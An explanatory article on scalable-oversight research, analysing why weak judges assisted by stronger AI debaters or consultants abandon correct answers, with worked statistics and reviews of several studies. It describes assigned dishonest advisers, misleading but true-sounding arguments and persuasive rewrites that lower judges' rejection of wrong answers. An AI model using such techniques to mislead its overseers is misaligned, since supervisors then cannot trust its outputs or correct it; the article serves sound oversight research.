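# Why assisted judges get known questions wrong: persuasion, distraction, transcript length and bias

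## How an assisted judge can get wrong what it would have got right alone

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how a weaker supervisor can reliably check the work of a stronger AI system. In many of its experiments, a judge, which may be a person or a small language model, reads arguments from an AI that knows more or reasons better, then decides which answer to a question is right. Researchers hope the arguments will make the judge more accurate, and often they do, but sometimes the judge wrongly answers a question that it gets right without help. The proposed explanations range from a clever false argument to a preference for whichever answer comes first, and they call for quite different remedies.

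Helping a judge in this way matters because of how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards whatever earns high ratings, which works only as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the point that this feedback has to stay accurate even when AI systems surpass human experts. Some of a judge's mistakes also do more harm than others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that endorsing a wrong answer in training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Since human judging is slow and expensive, experimenters often use a weak language model as the judge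 and a stronger one as the adviser.

### Direct answering, consultancy and debate

A protocol sets who argues for which answer and what the judge sees before deciding. Three protocols matter here, and the invented question "Which planet has the shorter day, Jupiter or Mercury?" can illustrate all of them. The right answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in about ten hours, while Mercury takes about 59 Earth days.

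Under direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two options. Suppose it picks Jupiter every time. Jupiter is then a known answer for this judge, and if its answer changes when it has assistance, the assistance is the cause.

In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, and the consultant has to argue for Mercury. It can write that Mercury is the innermost and fastest planet and orbits the Sun in 88 days, while Jupiter takes almost twelve years. All of this is true, but it concerns the length of the year. The judge may avoid the mistake by asking whether the consultant means a day or a year. If it doesn't ask, it may switch from Jupiter to Mercury and get wrong a question it would have got right alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes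 consultancy in a way that also covers ordinary use, when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

Experimenters usually assign the consultant its answer, so that it argues for the wrong one half of the time. In the open version, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also lists a harsher variant, "Propaganda", in which the judge hears one side and cannot ask questions.

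In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds, and the judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. In the example, the debater for Jupiter can now reply that 88 days is Mercury's year and that its day is far longer than ten hours. The debater for Mercury may answer that Jupiter has no solid surface and that its cloud bands turn at slightly different speeds, so "day" has no clear meaning there. This is true but irrelevant, since every band rotates in about ten hours, and the judge may not realize this. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that when neither debater could gain by changing its strategy, both would be telling the truth as convincingly as they could. That hope concerns debaters trained to debate, whereas most experiments so far, including those of Kenton and colleagues, prompt existing models to play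 the roles.

### Hidden articles and shared questions

In the best-known success of debate, the judges had little accuracy to lose. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Only the debaters could read the story. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments, with a tool that marked which quotations really came from the text. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50% on average. Model judges scored 48% when they saw only the question and 76% after a debate, while human judges scored 60% and 88%.

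Direct answering in such an experiment mainly shows whether the judge has already seen the stories, for instance in its training data. When a judge with 48% accuracy happens to pick the right answer and then changes it after a debate, it has given up a lucky guess, so the debate hardly overrode any knowledge. The gain from debate comes largely from the information that reaches the judge. Kenton and colleagues later found, on three tasks of this type, that every judge did best when it read the article itself.

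When the judge and its advisers see the same material, as they do with the planets, the advisers' only advantage is knowledge or skill, and the judge may be able to answer alone. For debate experiments, Khan and colleagues recommend consultancy as the baseline where the debaters hold privileged information, and the judge's unaided performance where the debaters are merely stronger models. Only the second baseline can reveal that help made the judge lose an answer it would have got right alone. A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time can make the judge much less accurate than it is unaided, so debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge less accurate than it would be with no advice.

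### The 2024 comparison that made the problem visible

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared all three protocols on nine tasks built from existing datasets, each with 128 two-option questions. Three tasks were extractive, with an article that only the advisers could read. One used images. The other five were closed, meaning the judge had the same information as the debaters: general college-level knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8KQA), synthetic logic puzzles (PrOntoQA), questions that invite popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and very hard science questions (GPQA). Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a strong model, played the consultant and both debaters. For each debate turn, it wrote four candidate arguments and kept the one it rated most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, with 150 words per turn. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5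 Pro, and they gave their verdicts without writing out their reasoning.

Debate beat consultancy throughout, but its results against direct answering were mixed. On the extractive tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On the closed tasks, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge that was equal to the debaters, did better alone than with a debate. GPT-3.5 did better with the debate (p = 0.037, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two protocols were equally good). For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). The number of rounds and the order of the answers did not significantly affect mean accuracy.

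Kenton and colleagues set the two losses aside. They argue that Gemma 7B is probably too weak to learn much from any protocol, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro is not a case of weak oversight because it is as strong as its debaters. That leaves the two judges in the middle, with "either small or no benefit". This is a fair way to read the data if the question is whether debate can supervise stronger systems. But the Gemini 1.5 Pro result is more relevant to how help can hurt, because a judge that is good at the questions has many right answers to lose. The one clear gain rests on a single p-value of 0.037, which is modest evidence when four judges were compared on closed tasks alone.

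Kenton and colleagues also suggest that because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks that ask for an answer outright, the same model may be less prepared for the unfamiliar task of judging a debate. They read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Six of the 12 errors on TruthfulQA came from an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour. Kenton and colleagues picked these debates because the final verdict was wrong, so the judge may have got some of these questions wrong even without a debate.

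All four judges are now old models, and the study is best treated as history. Results from newer experiments are still mixed. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and abstract-reasoning problems, and let the judge see the proposed answer. Debate beat consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in two. It helped only where the critic, the AI that checks the proposed answer, could tell right from wrong better than the judge could. Their study is little help in understanding lost answers, though, because direct answering in it means solving the problem from scratch, which is a different task from judging someone else's solution.

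### Counting lost and recovered answers

An average can fall for the plain reason that the judge lost answers, but it can also stay put while the judge loses a great many. Every question falls into one of four groups: the judge is right both times, wrong both times, right alone and wrong after the assistance (a lost answer), or wrong alone and right afterwards (a recovered answer). The questions it gets right both times count towards both accuracies and cancel out when one subtracts, which leaves an identity:

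accuracy after = accuracy before − share lost + share recovered

All four terms are shares of the whole set of questions. In a hypothetical example, two judges each answer 100 questions alone and then again after a debate.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right after debate | 68 | 52 |
| Right alone, wrong after debate (lost) | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong alone, right after debate (recovered) | 2 | 18 |
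| Wrong both times | 28 | 12 |
| Accuracy alone | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy after debate | 70% | 70% |

Debate had almost no effect on Judge A, but it changed 36 of Judge B's verdicts. With the debate, Judge B got wrong about a quarter of the questions it had got right on its own. The bottom two rows alone don't show this effect on Judge B.

That last figure uses a different denominator from the identity, and the two are easy to mix up. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, who study what a misleading note does to an AI judge, report a harmful flip rate: of the verdicts that were right without the note, the fraction that the note turns wrong. Judge B has a harmful flip rate of 18 in 70, or 26%, but a share lost of only 18%. To get from one to the other, write *a* for the accuracy before, *h* for the harmful flip rate and *r* for the rate at which the judge's wrong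 answers turn right. Then

accuracy after = *a* − *a·h* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

and the average holds steady when *r/h* = *a*/(1 − *a*). For a judge that is right 70% of the time alone, the assistance has to correct wrong answers at 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones merely to break even. At 90% the factor is nine. For the model judges of Khan and colleagues, at 48%, it is slightly below one. So the same debate, with the same power to mend and to spoil, can look like a great help to a judge that knows nothing and a hindrance to one that knows a lot, and part of the contrast between hidden-article and closed questions may be no more than this.

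The identity also gives upper and lower limits on the losses behind a published average. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for its answer before and after it read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a scientific or technological development. When they gave the judge no prior belief to start from, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044), and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068, short of the usual 5% threshold). Claude Sonnet 4 must have gone from right to wrong on at least 6.3% of the questions, and on as many as 21% if the debate corrected all of the 14.7% it had wrong at first. GPT-5.2 could have gone from right to wrong on anywhere from none to 9.6%. Only a count of the reversals in each direction can narrow these ranges.

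### Four explanations for a lost answer

The most obvious explanation is persuasion, where the transcript contains a case for the wrong answer and the judge accepts it over what it knew. If so, these errors should occur mostly where the case for the wrong answer is strong, and most should disappear when the experimenter replaces the arguments with neutral text of the same length, known as a filler control. Another explanation is distraction, where the extra text itself causes errors, whichever answer it supports. Filler should then cause about as many errors as arguments do, and more filler should cause more errors.

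Position bias is a consistent preference for the answer or speaker in a certain place, and verbosity bias is a consistent preference for the side that writes more. An experimenter can expose them by swapping the order of the arguments or padding one side with words that add nothing, because a biased verdict will follow the place or the padding. A judge may also lose a correct answer by chance, without being influenced by the transcript. If it guessed right the first time, or its answers vary from run to run, it will sometimes be wrong on the second attempt whatever it has read in between. These chance losses should be just as common when the judge answers the question twice without assistance.

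## Deciding which answers the judge knew, and how many it loses by chance

A judge that knows nothing about a subject still gets about half of two-option questions right, so a correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose a judge knows some answers for certain and guesses the rest. It should guess right about as often as it guesses wrong, so if it gets 80 questions out of 100 right, it guessed about 20 of those 80 and knew about 60. The estimate is crude, because some wrong answers may come from firm false beliefs, in which case the judge guessed less often. Still, as many as a quarter of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, and it can get those questions wrong when asked again even if nobody misleads it.

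### Rules for calling a question known

The simplest rule counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly once. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark of honesty in language models, applies this rule to the model's greedy answer, produced by always taking the most likely next token. If that answer is wrong, the experimenters sample twenty more with some randomness and call the question potentially known if more than a quarter are right. These tests are reasonable for open questions, such as the name of the world's largest freshwater lake, where a guess almost never succeeds. On a question with two options, a guesser would pass the greedy test half the time and the twenty-sample test about 98% of the time.

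A greedy answer also hides how close the call was, since a judge that leans 51 to 49 towards Jupiter gives the same answer as one that leans 99 to 1. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a model can even write a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a right one, because it chooses its words one at a time. The paper defines knowledge by whether the model scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones, however the question is phrased and whatever answer the model writes. But with only two options to rank, a model that doesn't know the answer will still rank them correctly half the time.

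Sampling the judge repeatedly is a better test of what it knows. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws 32 answers to each question and calls the question "highly known" if at least 85% are right, "maybe known" from 30% to just under 85%, "weakly known" if some but fewer than 30% are right, and "unknown" if none are. On a two-option question, a guesser would get about 16 right, which counts as "maybe known". It would need 28 to reach "highly known", which happens about once in 100,000 attempts. A judge that picks the right answer 60% of the time would reach it less than once in 1,000. With only five samples, the same judge would get every answer right about 8% of the time.

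Repeating a question helps only if the judge's answers can vary. A judge run at temperature zero, the setting that removes random sampling, will usually repeat itself word for word. A judge that always picks the option listed first will get 32 out of 32 on half the questions. Rewording the question and swapping the options between samples addresses both problems. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studies how models give up correct facts when a user contradicts them. It counts a question as known only if the model answers both the original and an independent paraphrase correctly. This rule is strict for small models. The eight models run locally met it on between 1.5% and 20.9% of 1,500 short factual questions.

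Asking the judge how confident it is takes much less compute, but some judges' confidence matches their accuracy better than others'. Before the debates run by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average confidence of 86 out of 100 and got 85% of the questions right. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B got 72% right, yet its average confidence stayed above 93 in every condition. A confidence threshold of 90 would count most of Gemma's guesses as known answers.

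Confidence that an experimenter computes from the model's own probabilities is more informative. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities and rescaled the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "b" to match its accuracy. When the model answered again with no advice and its earlier answer hidden, it changed its answer less often the more confident it had been, and the relation was nearly linear (R² = 0.93). This kind of confidence therefore identifies the answers most likely to change by chance. It requires access to the probabilities, though, which Kumaran and colleagues could not get for OpenAI's o1-preview.

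Another option is to keep only the questions that every model in the study answers correctly. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) did this with eleven models, keeping 920 of 2,000 questions about images. Every model is then tested on the same questions, and all eleven are unlikely to have answered a question correctly by luck. One of them may have, though, and the set leans towards easy questions. Like any rule that selects on correct answers, this one also fixes accuracy at 100% before the experiment begins, so accuracy can only stay there or fall.

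### Asking again with no assistance

The drop expected by chance can be calculated. Suppose a judge answers half of its questions correctly with probability 1 and the other half with probability 0.6. Out of 100 questions it gets 50 + 30 = 80 right on average, so an experimenter who counts a question as known after one correct answer will record 80 known questions. If the judge answers all 100 again, with no debate or consultant, and its new answers don't depend on its old ones, it will again get the 50 sure questions right. Of the 50 unsure ones, it will get 50 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18 right both times, 50 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12 right and then wrong, another 12 wrong and then right, and 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 wrong both times.

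| Out of 100 questions | 50 sure | 50 unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Right, then wrong (lost) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong, then right (recovered) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong both times | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The judge has lost 12 of its 80 "known" answers (15%) and recovered 12 of its 20 wrong ones (60%), so its accuracy is 80% both times. An experimenter who kept only the 80 known questions would see accuracy drop from 100% to 85%, even though the judge had not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

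The two counts match for any judge. If *p* is the probability of a right answer to some question, the judge goes from right to wrong with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and from wrong to right with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which is the same number. Averaging over all the questions, and writing *a* for accuracy, gives

share lost by chance = share recovered by chance = *a*(1 − *a*) − Var(*p*)

where Var(*p*) is the variance of *p* from question to question. In the example this is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A judge that is either certainly right or certainly wrong on every question loses nothing by chance. One that is 80% likely to be right on every single question loses 16 out of 100, a fifth of its correct answers. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal which kind of judge one has.

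Stricter definitions of a known question reduce chance losses but don't eliminate them. If the experimenter counts a question as known only when the example judge gets it right twice in a row, the judge still gets 10.6% of the known questions wrong on the next attempt. Requiring five right answers in a row lowers this to 2.9%, and requiring ten lowers it to 0.2%.

Dutta and colleagues give an idea of the size of this effect. They took 115 cases in which one of three small models had answered two wordings of a question correctly and later adopted a false answer under pressure. When they asked the original question again without pressure, the model was right in 108 cases. With a wording it had not seen before, it was right in 101. So 6% of the answers failed on a repeat and 12% on a paraphrase. These figures may well be too high for known questions in general, because Dutta and colleagues selected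 cases in which the model later gave way, and insecure knowledge probably gives way more easily.

Every question therefore needs a second unassisted answer as a control. If the example judge loses 25% of its known answers after a debate, the debate can account for only about ten points of that, because the judge would have lost 15% anyway. The control works best alongside repeated sampling, because the same number of losses can have different causes. Suppose a debate leads the judge to the right answer on all 50 unsure questions but persuades it to answer 12 of the sure ones wrongly. The judge again loses 12 answers out of 80, as many as by chance, but this time it really knew them.

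### A change of prompt can change the answer

Besides a transcript, an assisted judge usually gets a new role, answer format and instructions, and any of these can change its verdict. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the words "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question. The answer format can also cause grading errors. Dutta and colleagues looked at eight questions that one model had apparently failed in a fresh conversation. The model had answered three of them correctly, but their strict grader rejected the answers because they were full sentences rather than short values.

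This matters most for judges at temperature zero. They usually give the same answer to an identical prompt, so a control that only repeats the prompt finds almost no chance losses. In one run, Dutta and colleagues sent 276 requests three times each and got the same output every time. But a judge that favors one answer 51 to 49 may switch when the wording changes slightly, and adding a debate always changes the wording. The control should therefore use the same prompt as the transcript condition, with the arguments removed.

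Kumaran and colleagues built such a control. Their second prompt mentions another model's advice but replaces both the advice and the tested model's earlier answer with "xx". Any change of answer comes from random sampling or the altered prompt, and they use these changes as the baseline for changes under real advice. When they left the earlier answer visible and still gave no advice, Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer. A control therefore has to show or hide the judge's previous verdict as the real experiment does, because a judge that can see it tends to stick to it.

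### Before and after a debate, with no injected beliefs

Carro and colleagues' study, accepted at NeurIPS 2026, is one of the few that report lost and recovered answers separately. They wrote ten questions on each of ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, mirror life and quantum computers, and each question asks the judge to choose between a true and a false statement. In one, the judge decides whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research and then gave up on them. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from sources such as NASA materials, but no experts in the fields checked them, so some answers marked wrong may be correct.

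Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other within a round. The judges saw each debate in both orders, which makes 200 debates for 100 questions. Five judges were commercial models at temperature zero (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and three were small open models at their default settings (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B). Carro and colleagues also ran versions with human judges and with models primed with a true or false belief. The results here are for the unprimed models.

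| Judge and protocol | Verdicts | Before | After | Lost | Recovered | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 192 | 84.38% | 76.56% | 11.46% | 3.65% | .041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 190 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 8.95% | 2.63% | .068 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 198 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 1.01% | 6.57% | .044 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 198 | 86.36% | 84.85% | 5.56% | 4.04% | 1.0 |
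| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 198 | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0% | 3.03% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 196 | 91.84% | 91.33% | 5.61% | 5.10% | 1.0 |

Lost and recovered answers are shares of all the verdicts. Carro and colleagues don't report them for the open models, whose accuracy fell: Llama from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's fall was significant. Gemma must have lost at least a third of its right answers, and it ended slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance reversals can't explain that fall, since they don't change average accuracy. Most of it came from debates that put the argument for the true statement second.

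### Counting only the verdicts that changed

The p-values for the commercial models come from McNemar's test, which suits these data because the same judge answers the same questions before and after. Claude Sonnet 4 under consultancy gave 192 pairs of verdicts. It was right both times in 140 and wrong both times in 23, and these 163 pairs don't show whether consultancy raised or lowered its accuracy. The test uses only the other 29, of which 22 were lost answers and seven were recovered ones. If consultancy made no difference to accuracy, a change in either direction would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 7 would then occur about 0.8% of the time, so p = 0.008.

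An ordinary comparison of two percentages would treat the 192 verdicts before and the 192 after as coming from unrelated sets of questions. It would count differences in difficulty between questions as noise and give p ≈ 0.05. The paired test is more sensitive because it compares each question with itself, but it needs enough changed verdicts. With only five, the lowest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which occurs when all five change in the same direction. Dutta and colleagues got this value when they compared one model's answers to the original and reworded questions.

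Carro and colleagues then raised their p-values with the Holm correction, because a few of many tests will look significant by luck. The p-value for consultancy went from 0.008 to 0.041. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 17 answers and recovered five, which gives a p-value of 0.017 before the correction and 0.068 after it. The debate result narrowly misses significance, so these results don't show that consultancy harmed this judge and debate did not. When Carro and colleagues directly compared the judge's accuracy after the two protocols, they found no significant difference.

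The verdicts in these tests are not fully independent, because each question enters the data twice, with the arguments in both orders or with a consultant on each side. Carro and colleagues justify the standard test by noting that verdicts on the same topic were almost uncorrelated. McNemar's test also detects only a difference between losses and recoveries. GPT-4o lost 11 answers and recovered eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11 and recovered ten. The test rightly finds no change in accuracy, but, like the average, it can miss losses that recoveries offset. It is also unsuitable for a set that contains only known questions, because no answer there can be recovered and even six losses would look significant. For such a set, the experimenter should compare, question by question, the losses after assistance with the losses after a second unassisted answer.

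### The control that is missing

Carro and colleagues don't describe a second unassisted answer in either the main text or the appendices of their paper. We can still rule out chance alone as the cause of Claude Sonnet 4's decline, but only because it recovered so few of its wrong answers. Under consultancy it lost 22 of its 162 right answers, or 13.6%, which is less than the 15% that the example judge loses without assistance. But it recovered only seven of its 30 wrong answers, or 23%, while the example judge recovers 60%. If chance alone had caused the changes, Claude Sonnet 4 should have recovered roughly as many answers as it lost.

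A change of prompt need not produce equal numbers of gained and lost answers. The unassisted prompt shows the two statements and asks for a choice and a confidence score. The prompt after the debate casts the model as an expert judge, asks it to reason step by step, shows it its earlier answer and tells it not to rely on general knowledge. The printed consultancy prompt also bans general knowledge but leaves out the earlier answer. If the judges without injected beliefs saw similar wording, the ban alone could make a judge lose answers it knew. The request to reason step by step could likewise explain some of GPT-5.2's gain. If seeing its earlier answer made Claude Sonnet 4 stick to it, as it did Gemma 3 12B, that might be why Claude Sonnet 4 lost fewer answers after debate than after consultancy.

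The study gives good evidence that some judges became less accurate between the two answers, but it can't show how much of the decline came from the arguments, or how many of the 22 lost answers Claude Sonnet 4 had known. The existing data might offer a partial check. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.38% alone before the consultancies and 85.26% alone before the debates, on largely the same questions. If the model answered afresh each time, Carro and colleagues could match the two sets question by question and count how many answers changed without any arguments.

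## One-sided arguments that talk a judge out of a correct answer

Suppose a judge is 95% sure that Jupiter has a shorter day than Mercury, and a consultant then argues for Mercury. Whether the judge switches depends on how sure it was and how much weight it gives the argument. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief, combines the two exactly. A judge can apply the rule correctly and still give up a correct answer.

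### How much weight overturns 95%

The rule is simplest in odds. A judge that is 95% sure of Jupiter has odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in Jupiter's favour. The weight of the consultant's argument, *w*, is how many times likelier the judge would be to hear that argument if Mercury were right than if Jupiter were. The judge divides its odds by *w*, and in logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

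log-odds of the right answer after = log-odds before − log *w*

A judge who is 95% confident starts with log-odds of ln 19 = 2.94. An argument with a weight of 5 subtracts ln 5 = 1.61 and leaves 1.33, which is odds of 3.8 to 1, or a probability of 79%. The judge is less sure but still answers Jupiter. A weight of 19 brings the log-odds to zero and leaves the judge undecided, and any greater weight flips the answer.

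| Sure of the right answer before | Weight at which the judge is undecided | Sure of it after an argument of weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 75% | 3 | 38% |
| 90% | 9 | 64% |
| 95% | 19 | 79% |
| 99% | 99 | 95% |

Persuasion should therefore flip a judge's least certain answers first. Chance also flips these first, so a finding that unsure judges flip more often doesn't by itself show that the arguments persuaded them.

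Some of an argument's weight comes from the adviser's record, so a judge that sensibly defers to a more accurate adviser will still lose some correct answers. Suppose the adviser picks its own side, is right on 98% of two-option questions, and makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's. Its choice is then evidence of 49 to 1 (98/2) for that answer, before the judge reads the argument. A judge that was 95% sure of the other answer should lower that to 28% and switch. Over 1,000 questions, the two will disagree on about 68, with the judge right on 19 and the adviser on 49. A judge that always gives way loses 19 correct answers and gains 49, so its accuracy rises from 95% to 98%.

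Giving way to the consultant greatly lowers accuracy when the experimenter assigns the consultant's side by coin toss. The consultant's choice of answer then has a weight of 1, meaning it is no evidence of which answer is correct. If the same judge keeps giving way, it loses 475 correct answers per 1,000 and gains 25, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

A one-sided argument can still be informative if right answers are easier to argue for than wrong ones. To use that information, the judge has to ask how good a case the same consultant could have made for the other side. Mercury's 88-day orbit sounds impressive until the judge hears that Jupiter rotates in ten hours. Unless an opponent makes that comparison, the judge has to make it alone.

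### Wrong answers with and without a justification

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much weight models give to a one-sided case. Its benchmark, JUPE, is built from questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. The judges were fourteen multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Each judge saw the image, the question and one proposed answer, and rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Either "incorrect" rating counts as a rejection. Cai and colleagues held the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the text that came with the answer, which amounts to consultancy in which the judge can't ask questions.

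GPT-5.4 mini wrote the proposed answers and the explanations of 80–100 words. It got 84 of the 180 questions in the main set right and 96 wrong, so the wrong answers are a model's own mistakes. The supporting text took several forms. A plain justification explains an answer after the fact. A chain of thought is the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini produced together with the answer. The persuasive texts rewrite that reasoning using 41 rhetorical techniques, including threats, compliments, expert endorsement and storytelling.

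With no explanation, the average judge rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers. A plain justification lowered this to 29.7%, or by 12.7 points, and the chain of thought lowered it by 13.8 points. The persuasive rewrites lowered it by 12.5 points, no more than the plain justification did. Three language models, one of them GPT-5.4 mini itself, scored how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and these scores had no correlation with the fall in rejections. Threats, which had the most rhetoric, lowered rejections by 15.2 points in the version where the rewriter saw the image, and a technique that just packs in information, which had the least, lowered them by 14.4 points.

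GPT-5.4 mini was instructed to keep the original evidence and invent no visual details in its rewrites, so JUPE shows that rhetoric adds nothing when the evidence stays the same. It doesn't show what a stronger adviser could do if it were free to choose the most misleading facts.

The effect also varied widely between models. The eight open models lost an average of about 20 points, and the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B, went from rejecting 66.7% of wrong answers to rejecting 27.1% when given a plain justification. Four of the six commercial models lost between 4 and 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

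In most of these cases, the judges did not lose an answer they knew. They could answer only 52.1% of the questions themselves, and they already accepted most of the wrong answers without any explanation. Their firmest verdicts are more informative. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" and then saw it with a supporting explanation, it accepted the answer 36–39% of the time. With an empty explanation, which says nothing specific, it did so 10% of the time. That 10% is a rough estimate of how many verdicts change because of chance and the altered prompt. Subtracting it leaves reversals in more than a quarter of the firm rejections that can be attributed to the supporting explanations.

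### A lower bar for right and wrong answers alike

The explanations also made judges less likely to reject right answers. With a plain justification, the rejection rate fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. The average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about nine more of the 84 right ones, so its overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, can separate a judge that has become worse at telling right from wrong from one that has become readier to say yes. It treats the judge as placing each answer on an internal scale of how right it looks. Right answers score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts whatever lies above some bar. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The decision criterion,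 *c*, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the groups, so a negative value means that the judge accepts readily. Both follow from the rejection rates:

d' = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

*c* = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Without explanations, the mean rates give z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d' = 0.54 and *c* = −0.46. With plain justifications, z(0.297) = −0.533 and z(0.126) = −1.145, so d' = 0.61 and *c* = −0.84. The bar dropped by 0.38 standard deviations, while the distance between right and wrong answers hardly changed. The table below shows the same calculation for every condition.

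| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.62 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Explanation of another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

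Cai and colleagues computed the changes for each judge and then averaged them. Under plain justifications, the average change was −0.39 for *c* and +0.04 for d'. The 95% interval for *c* runs from −0.50 to −0.29, so the judges' threshold clearly moved. The interval for d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide for a quantity that started near 0.5. The explanations may have made judges somewhat better or somewhat worse at telling right from wrong, and 180 questions are too few to determine which.

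Measured in log-odds, the judges gave an explanation about the same weight whether the answer was right or wrong. That would be sensible if the adviser, GPT-5.4 mini, were usually right, but it was wrong on more than half of these questions. Because every answer came with an explanation, having an explanation gave the judges no reason to accept one answer over another.

A change in accuracy of less than two points matters more when the judge's verdicts train another model because, as Elasky and colleagues note, endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. A lower bar for accepting answers is easier to correct than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because one can tell the judge to be stricter. Cai and colleagues added a sentence telling judges to be conservative in accepting the answer. In the persuasive condition, this instruction raised Gemma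 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points, to above its level without explanations, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point. A stricter judge will usually reject more right answers too.

### Empty and mismatched explanations

The last two rows of the table are controls. The empty explanation is a fixed paragraph about salient features and spatial arrangement that mentions nothing in the image. The mismatched explanation is reasoning written for a different question from the same field, such as an account of Tajikistan's disease burden attached to a question about GDP.

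The empty text made judges slightly stricter, by 0.08 on *c*, whereas the real justifications made them more lenient. Adding text that looks like an explanation is therefore not enough to make judges accept more answers. The mismatched text made all 14 judges stricter, and they rejected more than half of the right answers. Their verdicts therefore depend on whether an explanation concerns the answer being judged.

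Neither control is quite neutral. Human raters gave both about 1.9 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.5 for the real explanations, and a judge may take a nonsensical explanation as a sign that the answer is wrong too. The empty text also ends with only "moderate confidence", which might make a judge a little warier. The controls do show that the support has to be specific to the answer. However, JUPE has no condition in which the support is specific but obviously false, so it can't show how far a judge checks on-topic reasons.

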